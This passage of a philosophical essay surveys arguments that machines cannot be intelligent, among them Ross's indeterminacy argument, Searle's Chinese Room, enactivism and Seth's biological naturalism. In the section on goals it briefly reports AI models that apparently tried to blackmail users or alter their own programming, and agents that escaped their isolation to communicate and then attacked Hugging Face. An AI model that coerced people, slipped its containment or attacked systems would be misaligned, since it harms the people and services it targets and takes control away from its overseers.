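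To show that nothing physical is like this, he uses an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke invented an operation called "quus", which gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Suppose a calculator has so far dealt only with numbers below 57.

| Numbers entered | Result of plus | Result of quus |
|---|---|---|
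| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Everything the calculator has done fits both operations. An engineer could type in 68 and 57 to find out which one it performs, but 57 is an arbitrary choice. Every calculator wears out eventually, so Ross chooses operations that differ only in cases the machine will never reach. One of his examples agrees with addition until a point 10<sup>40</sup> years away, and gives an answer one too high after that. No output will ever distinguish this operation from addition, even though the two are different.

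Ross says that the machine carries out neither of the two, whereas most people would say that we cannot tell which one it carries out. He thinks that a process really adds only if it excludes every rival of addition, and that nothing physical about the machine excludes them, however minutely we describe its workings. In his words, "The machine adds the way puppets walk." Since people really do add, Ross concludes that their thinking is not wholly physical, though he allows that it may also need something physical, such as speech.

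Ross's argument still has defenders. In *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, Ramos-Díaz (2026) applies a version of it to a very simple machine, a conductor that passes on as many electrical pulses as it receives. The computer scientist Edward Stabler had used this device against Kripke, arguing that it computes identity, the function that returns whatever number it receives, because the laws of physics guarantee that the pulses get through if nothing interferes. Ramos-Díaz then supposes that the device transmits nothing when it receives more than ten pulses. We could call it a limited device for computing identity, or a perfect device for computing "quidentity", which returns the same number up to ten and zero above that. Physics explains why the pulses stop, but he argues that it cannot determine whether stopping is a mistake.

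The argument separates humans from other animals as well as from machines. Feser (2013) defends Ross in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*. He explains that Aristotle and the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas took sensation to be material, along with desires such as a dog's desire for food. They thought that only forming concepts, combining them into judgements and reasoning from one judgement to another require something immaterial. For example, nobody can picture a figure with 1,000 sides so that it looks noticeably different from one with 1,002, but we understand the difference exactly. Feser is therefore a human exceptionalist and not a biological one, since he thinks that a dog has a living brain and feels pain but has no concepts. His argument also does not depend on consciousness.

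### Whether human thought is more determinate than a machine

Kripke meant his example to apply to people. Everyone has done only a limited number of sums, so a person's past use of "plus" also fits some version of quus. Kripke looked for a further fact about the person that would settle which they meant and could not find one. A feeling that accompanies adding does not contain the answers to sums the person has never done. Remembering an instruction, such as to count out two heaps of marbles and then count them all together, does not help either, because somebody could interpret "count" in an equally odd way. If Kripke is right, human thinking is no more determinate than the calculator's workings, so Ross cannot use determinacy to distinguish them.

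In *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism*, Dillard (2011) raised two objections to Ross. According to Feser, Dillard concentrated on Ross's use of Kripke. Feser thinks the objections fail but concedes that using Kripke raises questions Ross's supporters need to answer.

Ross thought it self-defeating to deny that humans add. Anyone who says that we only simulate addition has to know what addition is, and defining addition already means thinking of one definite function. He also found it unbelievable that people never think in definite forms, because then nobody would ever have given a valid argument, and there would be no logic or pure mathematics.

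This is a good answer to anyone who says that human thought has no definite content at all. But a critic can make the more modest claim that people mean addition by "plus" because of how they learned the word, how they keep using it and how others correct them. On this view, mathematics has only ever needed the ordinary definiteness that words get in this way. The critic can then deny that thought has the perfect determinacy Ross describes without contradicting herself, because her denial only has to be as definite as ordinary language. Ross would still have to show that no machine could have the same ordinary definiteness.

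It is also unclear how being immaterial helps. If no fact about a person's brain or behaviour makes them mean plus and not quus, anyone who posits an immaterial intellect must explain how that intellect does so. Ross admits that no known science could explain how the mind abstracts a shape from the particular thing that has it. He would say that a physical explanation is impossible, whereas his own is only missing, but this depends on his premise that no physical process is determinate.

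Critics of that premise say Ross confuses what we can tell about a process with what the process is. A list of outputs does not settle which operation a calculator performs, but the calculator also has circuits, which add column by column and carry where necessary. To compute quus, it would also need a way to check whether a number had reached 57, and an engineer who examined the circuits would find none.

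Ross put the point of divergence beyond the machine's lifetime partly to block this sort of answer. The critic can reply that the natural way to extend the machine is to imagine more of the same circuitry lasting longer, and that such a machine would keep producing sums. Ramos-Díaz calls this kind of appeal question-begging, because he thinks we have to assume which rule a machine follows before we can decide what counts as its normal operation. He argues that if physical facts are the only facts, no answer is correct, so the problem is not that we don't know the answer.

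Ramos-Díaz has a point about the conductor that stops working after ten pulses, because the two descriptions of it are about equally good. He is less convincing about a calculator, whose circuits either contain a mechanism that treats numbers above 57 differently or do not. Ross may be right that no finite object singles out one function over infinitely many numbers by itself, but a machine that gets every sum right may still be adding in a sense that matters to whether it is intelligent.

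The indeterminacy argument also implies nothing about what machines can do. Ross grants that a machine may get our results more reliably than we do. Catholic Answers, a website that defends Catholic belief, concludes in a popular presentation of the argument that even perfect manipulation of symbols would not amount to understanding.

### Feser's comparison with stage magic

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, takes the same view of LLMs in his reply to the *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues. They define general intelligence in terms of cognitive tasks. Feser says this definition is circular if "cognitive" means "requiring intelligence". He also thinks it is too broad to separate real intelligence from imitation. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal cannot use that definition to prove he has found gold, because pyrite is yellow too.

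Feser says that ability in mathematics or language follows from intelligence but does not constitute it, much as water's clarity follows from its chemical composition. He defines intelligence as the connected capacities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. In support, he notes that immaturity or brain damage can prevent a person's mathematical ability from showing. A commenter on the post replied that these can equally prevent a person from forming concepts or reasoning.

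His complaint about the gold is fair, because Chen and colleagues assume from the start that intelligence is a matter of what a system can do. But his own definition does not rule out machines, because a functionalist could accept it and then ask whether an LLM forms concepts and reasons with them.

Borrowing terms from the philosopher John Searle, Feser argues that machines cannot understand because their algorithms respond only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meaning. The letters of the word "love" usually go together with the concept of love, so a program that handles the letters skilfully can produce text like a person's. When the letters and the concept do not go together, the program makes mistakes, which he takes to show that it did not understand. Engineers may remove these errors with more data or better algorithms, but Feser thinks this only makes the simulation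 more convincing.

Feser compares this with the stage magic of Penn and Teller. However good their act becomes, nobody thinks sleight of hand could produce real magic. In his view, engineers likewise design computers to imitate intelligence by methods that do not require any. Chen and colleagues treat "it understands" and "it only imitates understanding" as rival explanations of the same evidence. Feser thinks this is as silly as treating "it is a trick" as the hypothesis that best explains a Penn and Teller show. In both cases he sees a "simple and straightforward conceptual point" about methods.

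If Feser is right, no test can show that a machine is intelligent, because a test can only examine what a system produces, and a good enough simulation produces the same things as real intelligence. Better scores, or even solving a famous open problem in mathematics, would show only that the simulation had improved. Yet he still takes a program's errors as a sign that it does not understand, though his view rules out taking its successes as a sign that it does.

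One reader of Feser's post asked whether any specific behaviour requires intelligence and will therefore always be beyond computers, or whether the dispute had no practical relevance. Another reader replied that behaviour has nothing to do with the matter. Feser's post does not name any such behaviour, although Descartes would have named two.

The comparison with magic works only because everyone already agrees that magic, by definition, excludes effects produced by ordinary means such as sleight of hand. Feser disagrees with Chen and colleagues about whether intelligence excludes computation in the same way. Other comparisons favour the other side. An aeroplane really flies, although it does not flap its wings, and an artificial heart really pumps blood. But a computer model of a storm produces no rain. The comparison with magic assumes its conclusion, because we need an argument about intelligence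 to know which of these cases it resembles.

Even our judgement about conjurors depends partly on evidence. A spectator who has no idea how Penn and Teller did something still concludes, by inference to the best explanation, that it was a trick, because a trick fits better with everything else they know about performers and nature. Penn and Teller also know how their tricks work, whereas the engineers who train an LLM design the process that adjusts the billions of numbers inside its network, but not the steps by which it reaches an answer. Researchers then have to investigate what the network has learned to do.

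Feser's claim that algorithms respond only to physical properties does not depend on the comparison. But neurons also respond only to physical signals, and no single neuron grasps the meaning of the thought it contributes to. A reader made this objection under Feser's post by pasting in a reply from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Another reader answered that followers of Aquinas agree about neurons, and that this is why they think the intellect is immaterial.

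That answer is consistent, but it makes Feser's point about computers depend on Ross's argument or another like it. Feser refers readers to his book *Immortal Souls* for the full case. People who think their understanding comes from their brains already believe that a system can understand even though none of its parts does, and Feser's remarks about algorithms give them no reason to think a computer is different.

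### The Vatican on human and artificial intelligence

The Catholic Church has taken an official position with some of the same roots. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education, accepts that AI can produce text and images with a speed and skill that often match or surpass people's, but says that AI cannot think.

The Vatican objects to using the word "intelligence" in the same way for people and machines. It says human intelligence is a faculty of the whole person. AI researchers use the word in a functional sense, and often presume that they can break the activities of the mind into steps for a machine to copy. In the Vatican's view, the Turing test shows the weakness of this approach because a system can pass by giving appropriate responses, regardless of how it produces them.

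The Vatican's account of intelligence draws on Aquinas, who distinguished the intellect's direct grasp of a truth from the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement. In this account, both belong to one human intelligence, and the capacity for abstraction sets humans apart from other animals. The intellect belongs to the soul but does not normally operate without the body. Intelligence in the fullest sense also includes openness to the ultimate questions of life and an ability to savour what is true, good and beautiful.

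This position combines human exceptionalism with claims about having a body. The Vatican says that AI cannot match human understanding partly because it lacks a body. It says that human intelligence develops through sensory experience, emotional responses and relationships, and that an illness or a sunset can teach a person something no device could learn from data alone. But if understanding depends on a soul that only humans have, giving a machine a body would make no difference, since animals have bodies and the Vatican does not credit them with an intellect. If understanding depends on bodily experience instead, a robot that learned by living among people might eventually understand. The Vatican also writes that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which suggests that at least some of the limits it describes could change with the technology, though it calls others inherent.

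Much of the disagreement with Chen and colleagues is about the meaning of "intelligence". A machine could do almost every cognitive task a human can without savouring anything, and the two sides might then agree about everything the machine did. The Vatican's denial that the machine thinks would still be a substantive claim, but the note supports it with Christian tradition and the contrast between how people and machines learn, and offers no argument like Ross's.

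The Vatican also warns that treating AI as too nearly equivalent to human intelligence may lead us to value people for the work they can do. This is a reason to be careful about how we value people, but it isn't evidence about whether machines are intelligent. The Vatican teaches that human dignity does not depend on ability, and that unconscious people and unborn children have it in full. People would therefore keep their worth even if machines turned out to be intelligent.

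In 2026, Pope Leo XIV issued an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, on AI. The Vatican's notice, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". The Pope signed the encyclical on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the condition of industrial workers.

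### Whether God could give a machine a soul

A person can believe that understanding requires a soul and still believe that a machine could understand. Turing answered the theological objection by asking why God could not give a soul to an elephant. He expected that God would do so only if the elephant also acquired a brain good enough to serve the soul's needs, and he thought the same could hold for a machine. In his view, people who tried to build thinking machines would then be no more guilty of usurping God's power to create souls than parents are when they have children.

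Turing did not accept the theology, but he would have found the objection more convincing if it had grouped animals with humans, as a biological exceptionalist does. The difference between living and lifeless things seemed greater to him than the difference between humans and other animals.

Two commenters on Feser's post made much the same argument as Turing while accepting that humans have souls. One wrote that people already produce new rational beings by arranging matter in the right way, with God creating each soul, and that God could surely give a soul to a machine too. Another commenter objected that a machine is the wrong kind of thing to have a soul. In Aristotle's terms, a human being is a natural substance with powers of its own, whereas a machine is an artefact whose makers impose its form from outside.

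The objection explains why engineering alone could not produce a soul, but not why God could never give one to a machine. Anyone who accepts that God might do so would need a way to tell whether a particular machine had received a soul, and would obviously start with what the machine could do.

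## The view that intelligence requires a living body

Feser's claim that algorithms respond only to the physical properties of symbols came from John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, who did not believe in immaterial intellects. Searle thought that brains produce understanding through biological processes, just as plants make sugar through photosynthesis. He concluded that no machine could understand anything just by running a program.

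### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) criticized claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he did not, although that isn't in the story. Some AI researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

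Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He follows the rules to match Chinese symbols by shape alone and choose which ones to pass out of the room. The people outside call one sheet a story, another a list of questions, and the symbols he passes out answers, but he doesn't know this. He would still not understand any Chinese even if the rules were so good, and he became so quick at following them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

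A computer running the same program would have nothing that Searle lacks. If following the rules does not give him an understanding of Chinese, it does not give the computer one either. In later work he set out the argument in steps:

1. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they consist of rules for handling symbols by their shape (syntax).
2. Minds have contents, because thoughts are about things (semantics).
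3. Syntax is not enough by itself for semantics.
4. So running a program is not enough by itself for having a mind.

Searle supports the third step with the Chinese Room. The thought experiment also challenges the other-minds argument, because the room would pass any typed test and yet, according to Searle, nothing in it understands Chinese. He replied to that argument that the question is what he credits other people with when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do.

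Ali Hasan, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that Chen and colleagues disagree with Searle here without addressing him. Chen and colleagues say that to have a model of the world, a system only needs to be able to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. The man in Searle's room can answer such questions in perfect Chinese without knowing that they are questions.

Searle accepted that understanding might not require carbon. He wrote that Martians might be able to understand even if their brains were made of different stuff, and that people might one day build a thinking machine, provided it had the same "causal powers" as a brain. He considered it an empirical question which materials have these powers, like the question of whether anything other than chlorophyll can carry out photosynthesis. He is a biological exceptionalist only in a loose sense, because he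 denies that any computer could understand just by running the right program but does not rule out thinking machines in general.

Searle never said what the causal powers were or how to detect them, which weakens his position. We can test for photosynthesis by measuring the sugar and oxygen a plant produces. But Searle's argument rules out testing for understanding by looking at a system's output, and he offered no other test. It is hard to see how he could have found out whether a silicon chip had the right powers.

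### The systems and robot replies

The most common reply to Searle is that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system, including the rulebook and the sheets of paper, does. Searle answered by supposing that the man memorises the rulebook, leaves the room and does all the work in his head. The whole system is now inside him and he still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system does not either.

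This does not follow as easily as Searle thought. Two separate processes would now be going on in the man's head. If you ask him in English what happened in the restaurant, he will say he has no idea, but if you ask in Chinese, you will get the right answer. Defenders of the systems reply say that the process that answers in Chinese is what understands, and that the man cannot report on it. Searle found this absurd, but he needs an argument against it, because inferring "nothing in the man understands" from "the man does not understand" assumes that the man would know.

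The thought experiment also draws much of its force from picturing one person with a rulebook, which understates the work involved. The language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, and it does roughly one multiplication with each of them to produce one word or piece of a word. A man who did one multiplication every second, without sleeping, would need about 5,500 years to produce the first word of his answer. This difference in scale is a reason to distrust our intuition that nothing in the imagined scene could understand, though it does not refute Searle's argument, which was meant to cover programs of any size.

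Another group of critics, at Yale, agreed that a computer in a room understands nothing, but they thought a robot might. If the computer received signals from a camera and controlled arms and legs, they argued, its symbols would be connected to things in the world. Searle pointed out that this gives up the claim that thinking is only handling symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from a camera and some of those he passes out move the robot's legs. He doesn't know this, and he still understands nothing. Anyone who accepted the systems reply will again say that Searle should look for understanding in the whole system rather than in himself.

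### Why staying alive might matter

Enactivists agree with Searle that cameras and motors are not enough, and think a living body is needed. Their school of cognitive science grew out of *The Embodied Mind* (1991) by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. They hold that a mind is something an organism achieves by acting to keep itself alive.

They start from the living cell. A cell takes in nutrients and turns them into its own molecules, including those of its membrane. The membrane keeps the other molecules close enough to react, and those reactions rebuild the membrane. If the process stops, the cell falls apart. Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana called this self-production autopoiesis. A car, by contrast, does not make its own parts, and it stays intact when left unused for a year.

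In *Mind in Life* (2007), Thompson uses the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar is food only because the bacterium needs it to keep going. An organism that has to maintain itself therefore has a point of view, however simple, from which some things are good and others bad. Enactivists call this sense-making, and *Embodiment and sense-making in autism* describes it as their notion of cognition in general.

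Enactivists can use this to argue that AGI is impossible. *Enaction for QBists* (2024) argues that a machine without autopoiesis, and the standards of good and bad that come with it, cannot make sense of anything and so cannot have general intelligence. On this view, a robot body would not help, because it does not constantly make itself as a human body does by replacing 330 billion cells every day.

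Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply similar standards to LLMs in more detail. They argue that an LLM is not an agent in its own right because it does not produce or sustain itself by its own activity, does not generate its own norms or goals, and mostly acts only when someone else starts an interaction. They call it a "library-that-talks". Birhane and McGann (2024) similarly argue that people who credit LLMs with human linguistic abilities wrongly assume that a language is a complete thing that data can capture. In their view, speaking is something people do together, with bodies and with something to lose, and a record of the words leaves most of this out.

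These are substantial differences between organisms and LLMs. Enactivists attribute sense-making even to bacteria, so their view need not come from human pride. But the argument for rejecting AGI also needs the premise that intelligence requires this biological kind of sense-making, which becomes less obvious as we move from bacteria to people. *The Problem of Meaning* says that organisms are at least concerned for their own continued existence, and that people also have many other concerns, often from social and cultural life. For example, a mathematician's standards for a good proof come from other mathematicians and their writings, not her metabolism, and an LLM learns from some of the same writings.

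An enactivist can reply that these standards matter only to a being that already cares about something. That may well explain why mathematicians bother with proofs, but not why a system that produces correct and original proofs without caring about them would lack intelligence rather than motivation.

Enactivism seemed much better supported when machines were bad at the things it says they cannot do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an important influence on critics of this kind, argued for decades that a computer could store millions of facts without knowing which of them were relevant in a given situation. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs point out that LLMs often do know which facts are relevant, at least in a practical sense. They share the enactivist interest in the living body and deny that LLMs understand, so they had no motive to exaggerate this success.

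### The uses of a screwdriver

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman made a bolder attempt to use biology to establish a limit on what machines can do. They say that general intelligence depends on finding new affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with goals. Their main example is a screwdriver, which can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door, scrape putty off a window or, tied to a stick, spear fish.

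They argue that nobody could complete this list, because the uses depend on which other objects are around and what someone wants to do. The uses also have no natural order, and no rule leads from one use to the next. You cannot deduce that a screwdriver would make a fish spear from knowing that it opens tins. They say organisms can find truly new uses, because organisms have their own goals and use whatever helps. They conclude that no algorithm can do this, because an algorithm can only work within a space of possibilities that someone has defined for it. They infer that nobody can achieve AGI within the algorithmic framework of present AI research.

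The claim that nobody can list the uses is convincing, but it does not show that a program cannot find them. Nobody can list all the sentences of English either, yet a program can produce new ones. Any use that a person could describe is a string of words, and a simple program with enough time could print every string of a given length. Most of those strings would be nonsense, so the hard part is recognising the few good ideas, and the argument about lists does not show that only an organism can do that.

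Roli and his colleagues could answer that describing a use for a screwdriver is different from using it, and that a screwdriver becomes a spear only for someone who is in a situation and wants something. But their argument would then depend on goals, and no longer on lists or algorithms.

Unlike Searle's argument, this one appears to predict observable failures. If only organisms can find new affordances, machines should do badly at thinking of unusual uses for things. Psychologists have long used a test of this kind to measure creativity. In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (2023), Koivisto and Grassini gave it to 256 people and several chatbots, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas scored higher on average, although the best human ideas matched or beat theirs.

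The study does not fairly test the whole argument. Ropes and candles are old inventions, and a chatbot's training data may describe many unusual uses for them. Proposing a use is also easier than making it work. A better test would be to give a robot a newly invented object and a problem that the robot's designers had not foreseen, and see whether it improvised.

If robots kept failing such tests while people and crows passed, Roli and his colleagues would have good evidence for their argument. If robots passed, its defenders would have to give it up or say that the robot had not found a truly new use, since its algorithm must have contained the possibility all along. The second response would make the argument untestable. The same could also be said of people, whose brains must in some sense have contained the possibility of a fish spear.

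Other researchers do connect the lack of a body with particular failures. McNulty describes a paper in *Neuron* by researchers at the University of Southern California, the University of California, Los Angeles, and Google DeepMind. They consider models that handle images and video as well as text but still fail at fairly simple tasks most people find effortless, and they suggest that these models struggle because they have no body. Engineers could test this explanation by giving a model a body, or something that does the same job, and seeing whether the mistakes stop.

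### Goals of one's own

The philosopher Tom Cochrane argued in November 2026 that AI agents pursue goals but have none of their own. By then companies were selling LLMs as agents that could work on a task for hours, so it was no longer enough to say that LLMs only answer questions.

Some people who are much more open to the idea of machine minds agree with him about present systems. In their book *The Emergent Mind*, Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland argue that human thought and the abilities of LLMs both emerge from large networks of simple units, none of which can think. But according to Science and Culture Today's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026), they write that today's AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own". Human designers largely supply the goals by choosing the training data and the rewards. People have brain systems that can maintain a goal for a decade or more.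 Suri thinks engineers could someday, with caution, build such systems into AI, so he sees the lack of goals as a fact about current designs that has no deep connection with being alive.

It is hard to say what makes a goal one's own. A goal can be one's own even if it came from elsewhere, because evolution gave people their appetites, and parents and teachers gave them many of their ambitions. Nor can the objection be that a system does only what someone has told it to do. A commenter on Daily Nous asked about experiments in which models had apparently tried to blackmail their users or alter their own programming. Another replied that these models were only producing the kind of text that the situation called for.

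That answer had become harder to give by the summer of 2026. Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn’t Human-Like?* (2026) recounts how 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate, after which about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, without being told to. Somebody who agrees with Cochrane can still say that the attack served some goal the agents got from their training. This is probably true, but people also get some of their goals from their upbringing.

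Enactivists have a clearer criterion, which is that a goal belongs to a system if the system's existence depends on the outcome, as a bacterium's does when it looks for sugar. LLMs do not meet this condition, since a model loses nothing by failing at a task. The criterion separates organisms from present machines quite well, but it weakens the link with intelligence. We judge how intelligently someone pursues a goal by how well they choose the means, and we do not usually ask whether their life depends on it. For example, a hired lawyer with no stake in the outcome can still argue a case brilliantly.

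### Seth's biological naturalism

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, is probably the best-known living scientist who ties the mind to life. His claim is about consciousness, which he carefully separates from intelligence, though people often cite him against AI. Seth (2026) says in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that today's AI systems are "arguably already intelligent, at least in some ways" and will surely get smarter. The essay won a 2025 prize from the Berggruen Institute and appeared in *Noema*, which had also published Agüera y Arcas and Norvig.

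Seth's academic article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* defines intelligence by what a system can do. He borrows Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of it as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". He considers a system conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, whatever it can do. Seth uses "biological naturalism" to mean the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and he adds that life need not be based on carbon. He treats AGI as still hypothetical, but his definition of intelligence does not exclude computers.

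Seth also blames human exceptionalism, but for making people too generous to machines, the opposite of the error that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe. In his account, we think of ourselves as special, know that we are conscious, and regard language and reasoning as our most distinctive abilities, so when a machine starts to talk and reason, we assume that it must be conscious too. Both accounts could be right, since the same pride might lead one person to deny that a machine is intelligent and another to conclude too readily that an intelligent machine is conscious.

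Seth's view justifies rejecting AGI only with the added premise that intelligence requires consciousness. Then, if consciousness requires life, intelligence does too. Seth does not assert this premise. He allows that consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence, but thinks that logic and the laws of nature probably allow either to exist without the other. One of his examples suggests that some conscious experiences depend on intelligence. To feel regret, and not just disappointment, a creature plausibly has to be able to reason about the future consequences of its actions and choose between competing plans.

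Masi (2024) defends something like the missing premise. *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?* suggests that even a body may not be enough for AGI, because understanding what words mean may require conscious experience. If some tasks require consciousness and machines are not conscious, machines should fail at those tasks. If a machine succeeded, that would be evidence either that it was conscious or that the task does not require consciousness. Such tests would be irrelevant to the premise only if "understanding" made no difference to what a system can do, but then it would also make no difference to whether the system is intelligent in Seth's sense.

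Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney known for his work on octopus minds, distinguishes intelligence from consciousness, as Seth does. He thinks that consciousness requires a nervous system with a certain kind of large-scale rhythmic activity. In September 2026 he told Nautilus that AI agents could be "cognitively extraordinary, without having the beginnings of an inner life".

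### Replacing neurons with chips

Functionalists have an old reply to the view that the mind depends on living material. Suppose surgeons replace one of your brain cells with a silicon chip that responds to every signal exactly as the cell did. You would presumably notice nothing. They then replace the rest one at a time until your whole brain is silicon. Since each chip sends the same signals as the cell it replaced, you would behave exactly as before, and it is hard to say when your mind could have disappeared.

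The philosopher Zenon Pylyshyn used this story against Searle in 1980. He argued that if Searle was right about the causal powers of brain tissue, a person whose brain cells were gradually replaced with chips would go on talking just as before, but at some point would stop meaning anything by it. Pylyshyn thought this was ridiculous. David Chalmers later developed the story into an argument about consciousness, and most of the debate has been about consciousness.

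Seth collects several replies. The philosopher Ned Block objects that the story begs the question, since anyone who thinks consciousness depends on the material will expect it to change as the cells are replaced. The person might not notice, because experience can change without any feeling of change.

Godfrey-Smith and the philosopher Rosa Cao doubt that the chips could replace neurons, which do more than pass signals along wires. For example, many neurons use nitric oxide, a gas that spreads freely through cell membranes, so a replacement chip would need to detect it in an impossibly large number of places. Some of a neuron's electrical spikes also seem to protect the cell from a build-up of harmful chemicals. Cao argues that evolution has made the brain's functions depend on its chemistry in so many ways that silicon probably could not reproduce them. If the partly silicon brain behaved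 differently, nobody would have any reason to think that its mind had stayed the same.

Seth says these points show only that we cannot take the story for granted, not that silicon minds are impossible. He is suspicious of conclusions that rest on "just imagining" something that nature may not allow. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that the story *proves* a silicon brain would be conscious.

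The replies are much less effective if the question is about intelligence. Block's objection does not apply to intelligence as Seth defines it, because that depends on what the system can do, which never changes in the story. Cao and Godfrey-Smith may be right that no chip could stand in for a neuron, but this is a reason to think that engineers cannot copy a brain in silicon, which nobody building an LLM is trying to do. Whether a machine with a completely different design can reason, plan and learn is a separate question, and we cannot answer it by listing the machine's differences from a brain.

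A silicon chip's function can also depend on its physical details in the way Cao describes. Seth mentions the work of Adrian Thompson, who used a process like natural selection to design circuits on chips. Some of the circuits depended on the exact position of their parts relative to the power supply, and others on the temperature of the room, so he began developing them in fridges. This dependence seems to come from designing by evolution, and it does not require living material.

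### Whether the body matters because it gives feedback

Conner had replied to Chen and colleagues' examples of Hawking, the alien on the radio and the brain in a vat by arguing that the point of a body is adaptive feedback. He also suggested that general intelligence might require a system to transfer its knowledge between domains, form new goals when it meets a new situation, and adapt as it pursues them. He presented this as a plausible view that some experts hold, not as one he could prove.

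Conner also pointed out a gap in the argument. People would surely call the alien and the brain in the vat intelligent, but Chen and colleagues are trying to show that LLMs have *general* intelligence, and a being might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. Story similarly worried that if controlling a body is a core human cognitive ability, an alien that can only talk by radio would not meet the comment's definition of AGI, however clever it is.

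The brain in a vat is a less helpful example of intelligence without a body than it first appears. In *Embodiment or Envatment?* (2010), Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson concluded that a vat able to keep a brain working would amount to a substitute body. It would have to supply blood, oxygen and sugar in amounts that changed from moment to moment with the brain's activity, and send signals that responded to whatever the brain did. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a brain could do without a body, but it is about what keeps a brain working, and a computer needs only electricity and cooling to run.

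Present machines get more feedback than critics tend to acknowledge. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries something else. Its environment is digital, but what happens there does not depend on what the agent predicts. A critic who argues that intelligence requires a body because it requires adaptive feedback must explain why this kind does not count. If the feedback must come from the physical world, robots can get it too. If it must come from the agent's own living body, the critic is simply requiring a body, and the need for feedback no longer explains why one is necessary.

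The two kinds of system still differ in what they do with feedback. Suri points out that if you tell a chatbot that Jane's sister Mary has a new baby called Allen, it can work out that Jane is Allen's aunt. But it holds this fact only in the text of the current conversation and loses it when the conversation ends. A person usually remembers such a thing after hearing it once. Newer systems save notes from past conversations and look them up later, and it is unclear whether this is more like remembering or consulting a diary.

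Science and Culture Today compares this with a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers about Otto, a man with memory loss who writes everything in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. Anyone who agrees can hardly object to a machine's database merely because it is outside the network.

David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, granted that LLMs were poor at spatial reasoning, which babies and animals do all the time, and said this was partly because the models had mostly learned from text. But developers were already training models on images as well, and he thought the weakness might be as temporary as the models' earlier trouble with arithmetic. If he is right, a body supplies a certain kind of information, and there may be other ways to get it.

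### Froese's change of mind

In November 2026 *New Scientist* reported that Tom Froese used to reject the idea of intelligence without a body, but that LLMs had led him to reconsider. Froese has a professional stake in the body's importance, since he heads the Embodied Cognitive Science Unit at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) in Japan and founded a conference series that OIST hosted that month. OIST's *ECogS 2026* gives the conference's theme as "From Embodied AI to LLMs and Back".

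His earlier position was demanding but did not exclude machines on principle. He and Tom Ziemke argued in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009) that putting a computer in a robot with sensors was not enough to give it a perspective of its own. An artificial agent would have to generate and maintain its own identity, as a cell does, and adjust its behavior to keep itself going. They meant these as principles for engineers.

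In 2023 he still opposed crediting LLMs with understanding, though he had begun to doubt the usual reasons. He, Christoph Durt and Thomas Fuchs asked GPT-3 a question from a survey about people's strange experiences during the Covid pandemic. It described growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus, in an answer that could easily have come from a real participant. Durt and colleagues observed that the claim that humanlike behaviour requires a humanlike mind had seemed safe as long as computers did not behave like humans. They also thought Searle's view that a program deals only in form and never in meaning was too simple, because it does not explain how an LLM can put words together in new ways that make sense.

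Their own explanation was that people have already put much of the meaning into the patterns of their language. They compared language to a glove that generations of hands have shaped. An LLM learns the shape of the glove from an enormous amount of text and can then produce sentences that make sense to us, although there is no hand inside.

Froese has since abandoned this response. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists *Sense-making reconsidered* as his and as forthcoming in *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*. The paper presents enactivists with a dilemma. They have long held that only a sense-maker could use language as well as LLMs do. So either LLMs are sense-makers, though they have no biological body, or using language that well does not require sense-making.

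He chooses the first option. He now holds that LLMs are a "novel non-biological form of sense-maker" with a distinctive kind of embodiment that technology provides. He still thinks that making sense of things involves some form of embodiment, but he has changed his mind about what can count as one. This position does not commit him to saying that LLMs are conscious or that AGI has arrived.

His argument is partly a reply to *The Blind Spot* (2024), in which Adam Frank, Marcelo Gleiser and Evan Thompson argue that no AI system comes close to grasping what is relevant. Froese says that this claim drew much of its force from AI's past failures, and that LLMs have now more or less solved the problem of common-sense knowledge in practice. He also thinks that the second option would weaken the enactivists' position too much, because if a system can talk intelligently about the world without making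 sense of anything, it becomes harder to maintain that lived experience is essential to human thinking.

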